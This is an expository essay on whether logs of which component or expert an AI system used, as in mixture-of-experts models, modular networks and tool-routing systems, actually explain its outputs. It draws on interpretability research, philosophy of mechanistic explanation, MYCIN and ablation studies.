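# Does Knowing Which Component Acted Explain What an AI System Did?

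## What routing records show and why they are offered as explanations

Many AI systems use different parts for different inputs. A language model may contain more than a thousand small sub-networks and use only some of them for each word, and a question-answering program may call a calculator for one query and a database for the next. A *component* is any separable part that people can identify as active, and a *routing record* is the log of which components the system selected for an input. This record is easy to keep and seems to help answer the hard question of why the system produced its output. Engineers therefore often describe these systems as interpretable, meaning that people can make sense of their computations.

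*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from AI21 Labs in which a neural network reads each question and sends it to a suitable component, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, or to a general language model when nothing else fits. The paper listed interpretability among the benefits because the choice of component often supplies a rationale for the answer, as in "1+1=2 because the calculator said so".

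The same paper reports an experiment in which this rationale fails. The team trained the network to pick out the numbers and the operation from questions written in digits, such as "How much is 58 plus 12", and then tested it on questions written in words. The system answered 15.6 percent of them correctly. (Training on words and testing on digits gave 98.7 percent.) Karpas and colleagues point out that every error came from the network passing the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. A log of which component acted would list "calculator" beside right and wrong answers alike. The entry would be true every time, but for the wrong answers it would direct a reader to the one part that had worked. A log that also recorded the calculator's inputs would have exposed the fault.

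### Four families of system

People make the same kind of claim about four families of system. In a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) language model, some layers of the neural network contain many parallel sub-networks, the *experts*, and a small learned function, the *router*, selects a few of them for each piece of text. This family matters most in practice, since *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the design the dominant choice for scaling up large language models. The word "expert" can mislead, because nobody assigns the sub-networks a subject. They are identical in structure, and any division of labour among them comes from training.

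In a network of named *modules*, a designer chooses each module's name and task in advance. One module might find objects in a picture and another count them. The designer may also fix the routing by hand. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a system that has to produce dialogue in Swahili, for which someone selects a dialogue module and a Swahili module. A record of that routing repeats the designer's choice and doesn't show how the network treated the input. Designers can let the system learn its routing instead, though the survey cites evidence that learned routing leaves modules underused and less specialized.

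Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which turns raw input into symbols, with a program that reasons over the symbols by explicit rules. The route through the MRKL calculator is a small example. The remaining family consists of pipelines and teams of agents, in which one model retrieves documents, another drafts a reply, a third checks it, and the log lists which model took each step.

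These records differ considerably in how much a reader can learn from a single entry. An agent's entry often includes readable text, and a symbolic engine's entry can include a derivation that anyone can check. An MoE model's entry is an expert's number and a weight, and a reader has to examine the layer that produces the entry to understand what it means.

### How an MoE layer works

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and carries each token through its layers as a vector, a long list of numbers. Call the vector that arrives at an MoE layer x. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which yields one score for each expert. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The layer keeps the k experts with the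 highest weights, runs only those, multiplies the output of each by its weight, and adds the results:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its *routing weight*, and the sum runs over the selected experts. The others have a weight of zero and do not run for this token. The purpose of the design is to save that computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites figures of 2 to 15 percent for the share of a model's parameters used on any one input.

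Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. It keeps two of them and rescales their weights to add up to one. The first expert returns a very short vector and the second a long one.

| Expert | Score | Softmax weight | Weight after keeping two | Length of output | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
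| C | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | not run | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | not run | 0 |

A's weight is nearly three times B's, but B's contribution to the layer's output is more than seven times as long as A's. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may still return a vector close to zero, so they measure an expert's activity as its routing weight multiplied by the length of its output. A routing record with weights contains only the first of these factors. Length is also only a rough guide to how much an expert matters. It measures how far the expert moves the token's vector, and a large move in a direction that does not affect the next word may matter less than a small move in a direction that does.

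Rescaling can also hide how close the decision was. If the last two scores were 0.9 each, softmax would give roughly 0.49, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.16, so B would barely beat C and D. Yet after the layer dropped C and D and rescaled, the record would still read 0.73 and 0.27. Not all models rescale. The gate defined in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the selected weights add up to one, while *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open language model that applies softmax to all the scores and leaves the selected weights unchanged. A weight of 0.27 is therefore a share among the selected experts in the first kind of record and a share among all the experts in the second. *Beyond the Trace* (2026), a study of a model that sends each token to four of 32 experts, makes a related point that when the weights nearly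 sum to one, the informative quantity is the contrast between one expert and another.

A routing record omits much of the network. The model adds y to a running vector for the token, and attention layers, which move information between tokens and in most designs have no router, add their own updates to the same vector. Some models also include what He and colleagues call shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router. The most certain fact in a routing record is that the unselected experts contributed nothing, and this applies only to a particular token at a particular layer. An expert not selected for the last word of a sentence may have processed the second word, and attention can carry the result forward to the last word.

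### What engineers train the router to do

These gaps matter more because engineers usually don't train routers to sort text in ways that people find natural. The main term in OLMoE's training objective, for example, is the error in predicting the next token. The other two terms are a load-balancing penalty on uneven use of the experts, with a coefficient of 0.01, and a penalty on very large router scores, which can make training unstable, with a coefficient of 0.001. No term rewards dividing the work among experts in a way that a reader could follow.

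Engineers need the balancing penalty because without it an MoE model tends to route most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest undertrained. Lasy and colleagues argue that the penalty can also keep experts from specializing by domain. A single sequence of text mostly stays within one domain, so a small training batch contains few domains, yet the penalty pushes the router to spread that batch over all the experts. If one batch is mostly medical and the next mostly legal, every expert ends up trained on some of both. This argument depends on the batches being small, so it looks weaker for OLMoE, whose four-million-token batches can hold a great many documents.

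Even designers who want an interpretable router limit each expert's share of the routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2025), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained small language models with 256 experts in a layer. They penalized any expert whose average share rose above 0.40 percent, just over the equal share of 0.39 percent, or fell below 0.05 percent. The ceiling tends to split a common topic among several experts, and the floor can push an expert with one rare topic to take on others. Ternovtsii and Bilak set these limits because 30 to 32 percent of the experts had gone unused under earlier settings.

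### The record of one sentence

Ternovtsii and Bilak also published a routing record for a whole sentence, "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews." For each token, it lists the top two experts in the first layer and the tokens most typical of each expert. "Film" goes, with a weight of 0.95, to an expert whose typical tokens include "film", "Qu" and "movie". "December" goes mainly to an expert for month names. From these entries alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the model sorts words by meaning.

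The rest of the record is harder to interpret. "Reviews" goes to an expert typified by a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign. "Positive" goes mostly to one typified by "is", "Bell" and "Mah", and the remaining 0.19 of its weight goes to the expert for months. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite "was" and "received" as verbs that share experts, but the expert they share is only the second choice for "received", at 0.24. The other 0.76 goes to an expert typified by "Dr", "considered" and "season". They attribute some of the odd cases to experts that track spelling rather than meaning. The record gives reason to consider this hypothesis, which may well be right, but cannot confirm it.

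Ternovtsii and Bilak's design offers modestly more than a list of selected experts. Each expert has a learned "anchor" vector, and the router's score is the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the anchor, so one can trace every selection to a similarity. An ordinary router also multiplies the token's vector by a learned vector for each expert; the cosine version then divides by the lengths of both vectors, which gives a bounded score. An anchor is still a list of 512 learned numbers, and somebody has to find out what being close to it means. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that this kind of reading remains possible for commercial models with closed weights. A company could release the list of selected experts without releasing its weights, but the anchors are themselves weights.

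A larger model produces a much longer record. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which makes 128 selections per token and 64,000 for a 500-token answer. In a single layer, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64. Nobody reads such a record line by line, so people summarize it by counting which tokens reach which expert or by labeling each expert. Any explanation they draw from the record is therefore based on the summary.

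### A weak claim and a strong one

The literature makes two claims about routing records, often without separating them. The weak claim is that a record is useful evidence about how a system arrived at an output. The record rules out some components, suggests where to look, and may help predict what the system will do. The strong claim is that the record is the explanation, so anyone who knows which component acted knows why the system produced that output.

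*Beyond the Trace* stays close to the weak claim. Its method turns a model's use of its experts into a list of 99 numbers and uses them as features to predict an outcome. This prediction does not depend on any claim about what an expert computes. The paper also groups experts into families with recognizable activation patterns, such as one that responds to words typical of method statements ("use", "find"), and presents these families as an account of how the routing is organized.

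Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, a survey of networks that switch parts of themselves on and off, that plots of routing decisions "almost always provide valuable insights into the predictions". They added that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analyzing such plots. This weakens the first claim, because without a standard for a correct reading nobody can tell how often the insights are real.

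Designers who assign components roles in advance tend to make the stronger claim. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) proposes a controller that might send a picture to a vision component, pass the result to a language component, and call an audio component if the language component queries for one. It argues that the design "exposes the reasoning chain for inspection" because the control decisions are explicit. This treats the order in which components ran as if it were the reasoning. People can inspect that order, but the vision component passes the language component a vector, and interpreting that vector is a separate task.

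*FPED* (2026) presents a brain-decoding system with seven experts named after large-scale brain networks. Its routing weights change with the modality, and the paper calls this change "direct evidence" that the routing follows neurobiological principles. The weights show how the router distributed its input among the experts. The paper's heatmaps, in which one expert responds strongly to food and faces, bear more directly than the weights on whether an expert performs the function of the brain network it is named after.

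Herbst and colleagues draw the boldest recent conclusion, that MoE models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level". Their evidence goes beyond routing records. They wrote a label for each of several hundred experts, tested the labels on fresh text, and measured how much particular experts contributed to particular words. They also warn that the labels can hide interactions between experts, and their advice to treat the labels as tentative summaries is close to the weak claim. Ternovtsii and Bilak are similarly careful, holding that similarity scores explain why the router chose an expert but expressly not claiming to explain what the expert then computed.

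The strong claim draws part of its appeal from ordinary engineering. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toward Transparent AI* that modularity lets people understand a system by analyzing its parts separately. For MoE models, the reasoning is that the experts specialize; that they specialize in something a person would recognize, such as medicine or arithmetic; that the record therefore shows which speciality the model applied; and that this speciality accounts for the output. Lasy and colleagues accept the first step but dispute the second, arguing that a typical expert handles a mix of unrelated fine-grained features. The calculator example bears on the last step, because the calculator's name did not account for the wrong answers even though it was as specialized and accurately named as a component can be.

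A record of which components were active can show that a component's activity correlates with an output, but not that the component was responsible for it. To get evidence about cause, researchers usually turn to *ablation*, which means removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example of an image classifier in which a single artificial neuron is solely responsible for detecting dogs. Removing that neuron should make the classifier worse at classifying dogs. The result of an ablation can still vary with the context and with whatever else the experimenter has removed.

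## Arguments about what an explanation must contain

Whether a routing record explains an output depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers and the builders of medical programs were arguing about that long before anyone trained an MoE language model, and much of what they said carries over. Someone who asks why a system produced an output may want to know up to four things:

1. Which component acted?
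2. What operation did it perform?
3. Why did the system select it?
4. What would have happened otherwise, for instance if that component had been missing?

An example in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a record of which component acted can explain. The networks in the study check a statement against a picture by running a short program of named modules. The statement was "All the dogs are black", and one of the two dogs in the picture was not. In the program, "find" should locate the dogs, "filter" should keep the black ones, "count" should count both groups, and "equal" should compare the counts. The network correctly answered that the statement was false, but "find" had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to training, which had merged two steps so that "find" was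 already doing the job of "filter".

A reader can tell from the list of modules which ones ran, but will get the operation wrong, because the module named "find" was doing something closer to "find the black ones". The list also doesn't show why those modules were selected. People had written the programs in advance in this experiment, but the log would look the same if the network had chosen the modules itself. Removing "filter" might have made no difference if "find" had already dropped the dog that wasn't black, although a reader would naturally guess that the answer would have changed.

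In an MoE layer, the router selects an expert because the expert's score is among the k highest. That explanation is exact, but it applies to every selected expert and leaves open what in the token's vector raised the score.

### Locating a function and explaining it

In philosophy of science, a *mechanistic explanation* accounts for what a system does in terms of its parts, what each part does, and how the parts fit together. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson describe two strategies biologists use to develop such explanations: decomposition, which is distinguishing the functions and structures that make up a system, and localization, which is attributing a particular function to a particular structure. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as rules of thumb that often help but sometimes mislead.

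Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, uses research on language in the brain to show how such work usually proceeds. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. Carl Wernicke then distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Researchers who follow this path often find feedback between the areas, and end up describing a system whose parts do different jobs while constantly adjusting one another. Bechtel thinks a major virtue of the crude first step is that new evidence can readily show what is wrong with it. By this standard, "expert 12 is the medical expert" is a good first hypothesis, but it would be odd to stop there.

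Bechtel also describes an early relative of today's MoE models, which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991. It had three small networks and a gating network that chose among them, and its task was to report either which letter it had received or where the letter was. During training, a network with no intermediate layer came to handle the location task, and a network with one came to handle the identity task. Nobody had engineered this division, so learned routing can produce specialists that a person would recognize. But the experimenters already knew there were two tasks and only had to check which network handled each, whereas nobody has a list of the tasks involved in predicting the next word of arbitrary text.

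A part may also have a definite job that nobody has listed. Bechtel's example is James Watt's governor for the steam engine, in which two arms swing outward as the flywheel speeds up, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. Each part has a task, but the tasks do not match the steps of a computer program written to regulate the same engine. Labeling the governor's parts with the program's steps would be a mistake, and labeling experts with school subjects risks the same mistake.

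In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses the term *mechanism sketch* for a description of a mechanism that leaves gaps. A diagram might mark a gap openly with a question mark. Craver worries more about gaps hidden by *filler terms* such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can make an unfinished account look complete. These terms are harmless as placeholders, but a researcher who forgets that they are placeholders has "only an illusion of understanding". "Handles medical text" is also a filler term, because it leaves out what the expert does to the token's vector.

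An account without gaps can still describe the wrong mechanism. Craver points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. He therefore distinguishes models of how a system could produce its behavior from models of how it actually does. The program for the black dogs was a model of how the behavior could be produced, but everyone would have taken it for a model of how it actually was produced.

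Craver demands the actual mechanism for a practical reason. Someone who knows it can say how the system would behave under a wider range of conditions, including ones nobody has yet observed. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a tube with a small trap in its floor. The few that succeeded seem to have learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over, when the trap no longer mattered. As with the chimpanzees' rule, nobody can tell from a rule such as "this expert is active on medical questions" when it will stop holding.

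Some philosophers think the mechanistic account requires the wrong thing of an explanation. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that neuroscience already contains explanations that fit neither localization nor decomposition. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes a common argument for such conclusions, that a system cannot be divided by function if a part of it behaves differently in different contexts. The dispute matters for experts that do many things. Such an expert's number alone leaves several operations open, but it can still belong to a mechanistic explanation when combined with a statement of how the expert's operation varies with its input. If a component does exactly one known thing, locating it establishes what it contributed, and the explanation still has to describe how the parts combine.

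### When the name of the component is enough

People can demand too much of an explanation. They want explanations for a purpose, and a technician who asks where to look to repair a system doesn't need a theory of the whole system. Craver himself accepts that the relevant information varies with the context of the question, though he adds that once the question is fixed, relevance is an objective matter. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik went further and held that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one, as Jonas and Kording (2017) report in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

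This defense of the routing record is a good one for a component that does one known thing and that engineers can test by itself. If every wrong price in a batch of answers passed through the same currency converter, the log is reason enough to check the converter, but it doesn't show that the converter is at fault. In the experiment with the MRKL calculator, every wrong answer had also passed through one component that was working properly, as the technician would have learned by typing in a few sums.

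The defense is weaker for a component that does many things. Retraining an expert to fix its medical errors will also change whatever else the expert does, and the technician may not know what that is. The merged modules in the network for the black dogs cause a related problem. Subramanian and colleagues note that when such a network gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which module caused the error.

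The appeal to purposes supports the weak claim, that a record is useful evidence, for a fairly wide range of purposes. It can't support the strong claim, because someone who asks "why did the system produce this output?" usually wants to know more than where to look.

### The rules of MYCIN

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs by applying if-then rules its builders had obtained from doctors. When it asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply and the goal the rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain, from weakened defenses to suppressed immunity, then to steroid treatment, and finally to which bacteria might be causing the patient's meningitis. Every entry was a readable sentence that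 stated an operation, which makes this a much better record than a list of expert numbers.

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982; published as a journal article in 1983) describes an attempt to teach medical students from these rules. Clancey found it "completely surprising" how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, as Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the article, but MYCIN did not contain that reason. Wallis and Shortliffe made the same complaint about a rule for combining two antibiotics, which left out the fact that the drugs reinforce each other.

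The printed rules also didn't show why each condition was there. Some applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition reflected an assumption that children are not alcoholics, rather than medical evidence, but on the page it looked just like the condition that mattered. And when a student wanted to know why MYCIN had considered one hypothesis before another, the correct answer was that MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Like "its score was among the highest" in the case of the router, this answer gives the cause of the selection but nothing a person would call a reason.

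Applying Clancey's argument to routing requires some care. A MYCIN rule is a component that does exactly one known thing, so the list of rules was an accurate account of how the program reached its advice. It would not have been accurate if each rule had done different things for different patients. The missing reasons belonged to the doctors, and the program never used them. A reader could therefore learn from the rule why MYCIN advised against tetracycline, but a doctor deciding whether to follow that advice would also need the reason for the rule. Clancey observes that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor with a gravely ill seven-year-old and no other suitable drug would want to know that the rule was meant to prevent harm to the child's teeth. Whether people actually decide better when they see a rule trace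 is a question for experiments with users.

Clancey thought that how much detail an explanation needs depends on what the student already knows and wants to do. The explanation of the tetracycline rule can go as deep as the chemistry of bone, while some rules need no support, such as the one by which MYCIN inferred that a male patient was not pregnant. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey adopted a view close to the technician's. He wrote that being a "glass box" is a relation between a system's design and the practices of the community that uses it, not a property of the system alone.

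### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

A critic might reply that MYCIN's record was incomplete only because nobody had experimented on the parts. Jonas and Kording ran such experiments on a system engineers already understand, so they could check the results against how it actually works. They used a detailed simulation of a 3,510-transistor microprocessor from early home computers and game consoles, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

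Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games but not the others. These transistors carry out small operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs during start-up and another does not. By the usual logic of such experiments, a researcher might conclude that some of them are uniquely necessary for Donkey Kong and announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor", a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Observing the chip without removing anything could also mislead. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of those Jonas and Kording examined had any direct connection with it.

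Every transistor on this chip has one known function, which is the same in all three games, but knowing which transistor was active explains almost nothing about Donkey Kong. A component therefore needs a single known function that is also at roughly the level of the question. "Adds two numbers" is the right level for explaining a sum, but a question about a game needs a function at a far higher level than "switches a current".

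An expert in a language model is much larger than a transistor, and one could object that it is more like a whole section of the chip. Jonas and Kording anticipated this objection. They say that removing the entire graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they regard knowing where a function sits, at any scale, as only the beginning of understanding. They wanted to understand how circuits produce computation as computer engineering students do, which is a high standard, and a person can explain a single wrong answer with much less. They also concede that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

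A transistor can look specific to Donkey Kong simply because the comparison includes only two other games, and a fourth game might well need it. Any label for an expert likewise depends on the texts used to derive it. If an expert does many things, a narrow set of texts may reveal only one of them.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Medical students have long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey mentions that biologists have since discredited this account of the low glucose. The account leads students to the right diagnosis even though it is false.

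In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how *plausible* an explanation is from how *faithful* it is. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it.

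An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

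A routing record comes from the router's own decisions, so it is faithful about selection, more or less by construction. Unfaithfulness comes in when a reader goes from "expert 12 was active" to "the model drew on its medical knowledge". That inference is fairly safe if tests have shown that the component does only one thing. If the component does many things, readers will tend to pick whichever fits the output. An expert that responds to both drug names and semicolons will look like a medical expert whenever the answer is about medicine.

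Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any other. They cite attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word draws on the others. Some researchers had presented these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The warning applies to the statement by Herbst and colleagues that MoE models are inherently interpretable at the level of experts.

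It is less clear what the tests should be. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests assume that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a faithful method has to explain both alike. Craver's logarithmic sticks are a counterexample, since they give the same products as long multiplication by a different process. Routing records fail the test trivially, because renumbering the experts in a layer changes every record without changing any output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, and they ask for graded measures that would let people call a method faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

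### Observation, intervention and the single case

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to language models, using the refusal of harmful requests as an example. The table adapts it to an expert.

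| Level | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is expert 12 active more often when the model refuses? | Routing records and outputs |
| Intervention | Does switching off expert 12 change how often the model refuses? | An experiment over many prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if expert 12 had been off? | The original run, plus an account of what stays fixed |

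Evidence that a component is active when an output occurs doesn't show that changing the component would change the output, because a third factor may cause both. In an MoE layer, the information in the token's vector could always be such a factor, since the router reads it and it also reaches later layers without passing through the experts. For example, information about a threatening phrase could lead the router to pick expert 12 and, by the other path, lead the model to refuse. Expert 12 would then be active during refusals without contributing to them. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found that routing statistics did not reliably predict which experts mattered when removed.

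Intervening on a component can also mislead. Joshi and colleagues stress that a component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. Changing its activity may be enough to cause a refusal, even though the model has other ways of refusing. An experimenter can just as easily overlook a component that matters. If either of two experts can do a job, removing one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither does it.

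Joshi and colleagues say that rerunning a prompt with an expert switched off is not enough to reach the counterfactual level without a model of what else stays fixed, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really claims about intervention. That seems too strict for a neural network, where every number is recorded and the computation is repeatable. But they are right that "without expert B" needs a definition. In the four-expert layer of the earlier table, A and B ran with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Setting B's output to zero leaves A's weight at 0.73. Excluding B before the selection brings in C, and after rescaling A has 0.87 and C has 0.13. The two procedures may lead to different next words, and both are fair readings of "without expert B".

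The distinction between an average effect and a single case matters more for some components than for others. If a component does one known thing, such as addition, people can often work out what a different input would have produced without running anything. An average can mislead badly when the component does many things. For example, an expert that raises the probability of refusal on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it may have determined the outcome in every case.

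Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their findings. They judged that 53.5 percent of 185 claims, taken from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, used language that readers could take as stronger than the method supported. A language model did most of the labeling, and the figure falls to 47 percent under a more lenient treatment of conventional phrases. Joshi and colleagues say the figure does not show that the findings are wrong. Two of the verbs they count among the strongest claims, "encodes" and "represents", are also on Craver's list of filler terms. A reader can therefore take such a verb to mean that the complete mechanism is known when the researcher used it for an unknown process.

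Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position of Neel Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. By that standard, if routing records predicted a model's errors, nobody would need to know whether the experts caused them. Joshi and colleagues answer that such success may not carry over to new inputs, and that without knowing why a method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. How serious this is depends on the use. A team that only wants to flag doubtful answers for checking can retest its predictor on fresh inputs every month, but a team that plans to make a model safer by deleting an expert needs to know what the deletion will do.

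## Observational studies of which inputs reach which expert

The most direct way to find out whether experts specialize by subject is to count. Researchers take texts of known subject, such as biology abstracts, court filings and computer code, run them through an MoE model, and log which experts the router selects for each token. For every expert and every subject, they then compute a share:

share = tokens of that subject sent to the expert ÷ all tokens of that subject

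If a router spread every subject evenly, the share of tokens reaching each expert would equal the number of experts selected per token divided by the total number of experts. This share is 25 percent when the model selects 2 of 8 experts and 12.5 percent when it selects 8 of 64. Researchers usually draw this baseline on their charts, but the comparison between subjects matters more. An expert that receives 40 percent of the tokens on every subject is heavily used but not specialized, while one that receives 40 percent on legal text and 5 percent elsewhere appears to specialize in legal text.

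### Conflicting counts

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, ran such a count on Mixtral, an open model with 8 experts in each of its 32 layers. They used The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and looked at the first layer, a middle one and the last. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were spread across the experts in very similar proportions, and only a set of computer-generated maths problems differed slightly. The patterns they did notice were closer to grammar. For example, the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance.

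*OpenMoE* (2024), published a month later, reported similarly flat counts for another open model across books, web pages and code, and then examined finer divisions. Routing differed little between programming languages but more between natural languages. Simplified and Traditional Chinese went disproportionately to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean to another. The clearest pattern was in individual tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. The tokens sent most often to one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those sent most often to another included "have", "has" and "had". The paper concluded that routing is based on the token, largely regardless of its context.

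Routing by token complicates every count by subject. OpenMoE's router tended to send both maths and code to expert 21, which a researcher might have taken for an expert in formal reasoning. The developers trace this to the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both subjects and tend to go to expert 21. Since subjects differ in vocabulary, a router that sorted only by token would still produce differences between subjects. To separate the effect of subject from that of token, a researcher has to compare the same token across subjects.

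Muennighoff and colleagues found much stronger subject patterns in OLMoE later that year. One expert in the first layer was active for nearly every token of the scientific papers, and papers and code often shared experts in a middle layer, while general web text was spread evenly across experts. They ran the same count on Mixtral and again found little difference between subjects, so the contrast comes from the models rather than the method. They also counted by token and found that routing in later layers followed the token the model was about to predict more than the one it had just read. One expert's typical tokens were "Jesus", "Quran", "pray" and similar words, which would fit either a specialist in religion or a specialist in religious vocabulary.

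The OpenMoE and OLMoE papers suggest the same reason for Mixtral's flat routing. Mixtral's makers probably copied a finished ordinary model into every expert and then trained further, so the experts started out alike. OpenMoE supports this by reporting strong sorting by token in DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. The explanation is plausible but not established, because these models differ in many other ways.

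Newer studies still disagree about whether experts specialize by domain. Lasy and colleagues found that the share of routing from each part of The Pile stayed close to that part's share of the dataset, as would be expected if each expert handles a mix of unrelated features. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and reported that domain-specific experts exist. Both results could be correct, because a few specialists among hundreds of experts barely change the overall distribution. Designers can also train for specialization directly. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), models trained in the ordinary way, with or without load balancing, showed only a diffuse match between tasks and experts. Adding a training term for task routing sent most of each task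 to one expert, at about the same accuracy.

### Why similar inputs share experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain these patterns by the arithmetic of the router. The router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so the difference between two tokens' scores is simply the matrix times the difference between their vectors. When the vectors are close, the scores have to be close. Their Proposition 1 makes this precise:

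‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two tokens, and P is the router's matrix. Double bars denote the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the most it can stretch one. Π keeps the part of a vector along the main directions in the data, and I − Π keeps the rest. The gap between two tokens' scores is at most a fixed factor times the gap between their vectors along the main directions, plus a remainder that is small if those directions capture nearly all the variation. The proof splits the difference between the vectors into the part along the main directions and the rest, then uses the fact that the sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together.

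To test the proposition, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close vectors had similar scores, but those with distant vectors sometimes had similar scores too.

Distant vectors can get close scores because the router discards most of the information in them. A router for 64 experts turns a vector of, say, 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so the vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. In a smaller case, a router might take vectors of three numbers and use the first number as expert A's score and the second as expert B's. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) would both go to A, even if the third number distinguishes a poem from a tax form. So although similar inputs share experts, dissimilar inputs can share them too. The paper's abstract calls similarity of internal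 states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar use of experts, but the proposition and the test support only "sufficient", so they don't justify inferring what an input was like from a routing record.

A tiny change in the vector can change which expert is selected when the scores are close, which complicates even the direction of the proposition that the evidence supports. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick deleted the minor directions from the vectors, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. The lower entries in a routing record therefore depend partly on details that the proposition treats as a remainder.

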